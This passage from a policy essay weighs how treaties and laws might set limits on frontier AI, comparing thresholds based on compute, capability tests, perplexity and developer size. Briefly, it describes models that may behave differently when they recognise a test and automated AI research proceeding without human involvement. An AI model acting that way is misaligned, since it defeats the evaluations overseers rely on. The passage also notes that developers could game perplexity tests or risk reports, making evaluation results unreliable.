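A treaty also needs a way to loosen its limits if AI becomes safer to develop. Scher and colleagues list conditions for this, such as years of success in alignment research, but do not specify the details. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a treaty that caps training compute could do this. The cap rises when states meet a "relaxation condition", and the agreement ends when a "termination condition" is met.

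Finke looked for precedents in nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties, but not in the Chemical Weapons Convention. None specified what would have to be true for the restrictions to end. Most set a duration or let members withdraw. He then graded seven kinds of condition by how accurately they track the risk, how easily states could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before.

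A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't indicate whether larger models are safe. An absence of AI incidents under the treaty would be only weak evidence that they were, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the risk best, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. Finke describes a system that no tester could defeat on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of attacks. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty body that had raised the cap after the first result would have acted too soon.

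Finke therefore recommends that states impose the cap first and settle the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

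This plan leaves governments more control than the MIRI draft, where the limits continue until the Executive Council agrees to change them. It also makes the agreement easier to end, because a government that wanted to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition for five years.

Finke acknowledges that models would keep improving under a fixed cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years allow models that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start, about half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The new organisation would have to take this into account before raising the cap, since capabilities would already have grown under the 10²⁴ cap without any evidence that they were safe.

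## Tiers based on capability, prediction error or developer size

A threshold in FLOP needs regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Some laws and proposals therefore use other quantities, such as what a model can do, how well it predicts text, or how large its developer is. A quantity used to define treaty tiers should be known to developers before training, verifiable by outsiders, indicative of danger, and valid even as methods improve. Developers know training compute in advance, but outsiders can check it only when developers cooperate, it indicates danger only roughly, and thresholds based on it become outdated.

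### Capability tiers in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part of this definition resembles the MIRI draft's, but "disempowerment" also covers a system that takes control without killing anyone.

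The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so one tier would remain exempt from the pause.

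Neither news report gives a compute figure for the pause. Both describe its scope only as "advanced" or "the most advanced" AI. A developer planning a run would need a more exact definition, especially since some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The simplest way for the department to provide one would be to set a FLOP threshold.

The precursor characteristics are also hard to apply. A model may help a novice a great deal with a weapon but not help a trained chemist at all, so "uplift" means little until someone specifies whom the model is helping and what they could do without it. The item on deception, read literally, could cover chatbots already on sale, because they can write a convincing lie on request. The department would have to turn each item into a test with a pass mark, and the strictness of the ban would depend largely on the tests and pass marks it chose.

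### Amodei's thresholds

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for American legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or an accredited third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
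- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A developer whose new model was much more capable than earlier ones would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

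The last principle creates capability tiers, but the summary does not include the levels or the tests for them. Amodei's June proposal on behalf of his company was milder. It discussed ways to block or deter deployment, while the November principles would also let the authorities stop training.

The waiting period applies to a jump in capability, so it needs no absolute scale. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. Suppose a company needs four months to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months and give researchers time to study each model, but it would not limit how much each model could improve on the last. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying the proposals would let the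 industry "get dangerously close to the line".

Some proposals focus on one capability, the ability to do AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that the government define the point at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI down would be worthwhile, and present the recommendation as preparation. They also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, which would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That trigger would catch an efficient model that a FLOP threshold missed. But it depends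 on what a model "has demonstrated", so a developer that avoided looking for the ability might have nothing to report.

### How well capability can be tested

Capability tracks danger better than any other quantity considered here. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whether it took 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A tier defined by capability also stays valid as training improves, although the tests used to measure capability become outdated. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4. A treaty body would therefore need a steady supply of harder tests.

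Tiers based on capability are hard to apply before training because developers don't yet reliably know what a model will be able to do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think regulating models case by case would fail for this reason. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a licence based on capability tests could be worse than no licence, because it would give false reassurance. Their argument is weaker against tests that only add restrictions, such as a rule that stops a training run when a model fails.

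Outsiders need access to a model to test its capabilities, and even then they may miss some, for example because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Pachocki expects more of this awareness in future models. Developers can also shape their own risk reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He supports requiring the reports, but wants to know who would audit them and what would happen if they were inadequate.

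### What perplexity measures

OpenAI has proposed thresholds on prediction error, measured as perplexity. This is another way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws, which averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for that loss:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the test text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.77, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

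In his essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's internal code. The third column below gives the probability that would produce the same score if the model assigned it to every correct token. This assumes that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
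| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's intelligence, while post-training and prompting mostly draw it out. A measure of pre-training should therefore show when to expect new abilities, even if nobody knows which ones. He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of better pre-training methods as early as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. Better methods lower the loss, so a perplexity threshold would detect this change even if FLOP totals did not rise.

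### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not propose either figure as the limit.

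Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model. They give no number and do not say who would enforce the limits. Perplexity also cannot measure a model's intelligence relative to people, because a score of 0.70 does not show which human tasks the model can do.

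### Problems with a perplexity threshold

Developers using familiar methods can forecast perplexity before a training run more easily than capability test results, because scaling laws directly predict loss, which determines perplexity. Inspectors could also measure perplexity during the run and stop training at an agreed value. The forecast would be less reliable for unfamiliar methods, but inspectors could still take the measurements.

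The main weakness of a perplexity threshold is that it leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same in OpenAI's figures as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A perplexity threshold could easily have put both in the same tier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative about the newest models. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement.

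Scores from different developers are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the first has a better average. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but scores would still depend on the training data. A model trained mostly on medical papers could do badly on OpenAI's code and still be dangerous. Pachocki himself considers code a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

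A developer trying to stay in a lower tier could easily produce a bad score. It could submit an early checkpoint or alter the model to spread its probabilities too widely. Keeping the test text secret would not prevent this. Inspectors would have to run the test themselves on a model they knew was the finished one.

The numbers are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. An improvement in log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's code would remove 44 per cent of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible value were 0.60, but 19 per cent if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to correspond to larger increases in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would not represent equal steps in risk.

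Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. Another METR employee, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone because so much of the progress comes from efficiency gains. Both comments support publishing the scores. The evidence for a prohibition at any particular score is thin because it comes mostly from one company's models and one collection of code.

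### Rules based on developer size

California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with one for company size. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties.

Anthropic (2026) proposes a similar combination in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the American government. The framework would cover developers that built models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The dollar amounts would rise with inflation, and an agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

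A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earned $50 million and spent $300 million on research would be exempt, while a company with $2 billion in AI revenue and an identical model would have to test it, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. The exemption is significant because the $1 billion research threshold would pay for more than 140 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million each.

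A company knows its size before it trains a model, and auditors already check its accounts. But size is a better guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork and how many people its products reach than to what its models can do. As training becomes cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build models that only large companies can build now. Anthropic recognises that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

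Developer size is even less useful in a treaty. A military laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget, and a state could divide a programme among several institutes. A rule that exempted small developers would exempt some of the projects that rivals fear most.

### Combining the measures

Each measure has different weaknesses:

| Measure | Known before training | Checkable by outsiders | Tracks danger | Stays valid as methods improve |
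|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | With access to chips and records | Roughly | No |
| Capability | Poorly | With access to the model | Best of the four | Yes, with new tests |
| Perplexity | Can be forecast | With access to the model and a common test | Indirectly | Only for pre-training |
| Developer size | Yes | From audited accounts | Weakly | No |

A combined design uses compute to decide who must declare a training run and tests to decide what happens next. The EU's AI Act already does part of this. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. It considers the model's parameters, training data,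 compute, types of input and output, test results, autonomy and access to tools, and number of users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the EU's threshold. If tests showed that it could do as much as larger models, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, and DeepSeek could ask for a reassessment after six months. This power can cover models made capable by efficient training or distillation, which a fixed threshold misses. It does not cover a specialised protein model, because the act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. Designation brings the same duties as exceeding the threshold. It does not ban the model, but the Commission can separately require a developer to restrict or withdraw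 a model.

A treaty could apply tests earlier, during training. For example, a developer might declare a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and forecast a final log-perplexity of 0.72 on a common test. Inspectors would measure the score as training proceeded. At 0.80 and again at 0.75, the run would pause while they tested a checkpoint's weapons knowledge, its ability to do AI research, and how well people could monitor its behaviour. Training would continue unless the checkpoint failed, in which case the run would stop and the developer would have to secure the checkpoint. If the score reached 0.75 much earlier than forecast, inspectors would also have a warning that the developer's methods were more efficient than the treaty assumed.

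The compute threshold for declarations would still have to fall over time, or inspectors would never see efficient training runs that stay below it. The pauses also wouldn't address MIRI's concern that a test may come too late.

### From company promises to treaty rules

None of these rules binds rival powers. SB 53 is a state law, and the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are. The Sanders–Casar bill is domestic and unlikely to pass Congress, but it would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Roll Call reports that Casar said some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

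OpenAI's limits would be voluntary industry standards. Amodei's principles are suggestions for legislation, though Anthropic has begun to act on some of them. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027 and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. The company could reverse either decision. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says Anthropic's lobbying has not matched Amodei's essay. According to Common Dreams, he said the only bill the company had promoted was an industry draft that would limit the government's power to block dangerous models.

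Rival states would have to agree on exact tests and pass marks before they could rely on capability or perplexity. The United States and China have no court that both would trust to interpret a phrase like "sufficient safeguards", though it may work between a company and its own government, which can settle disputes in court. Each side would also need to run the tests on the other's models, perhaps on a neutral cluster, without being able to copy them. The results are also sensitive. OpenAI hesitated to publish its perplexity scores because competitors could use them to see where it stands, and a government would be more reluctant to reveal how well a military model finds software flaws.

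Inspectors would then need proof that the model they tested was the one the developer had trained and was using. Saved checkpoints and training records could show that the two match, but these methods still need research. Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other.

Even perfect tests apply only to models that a state presents. If a government submits its best declared model, which scores 0.76, while a secret laboratory trains another to 0.69, no capability or perplexity test would reveal the second model. A treaty with capability tiers would therefore still need to account for hardware.
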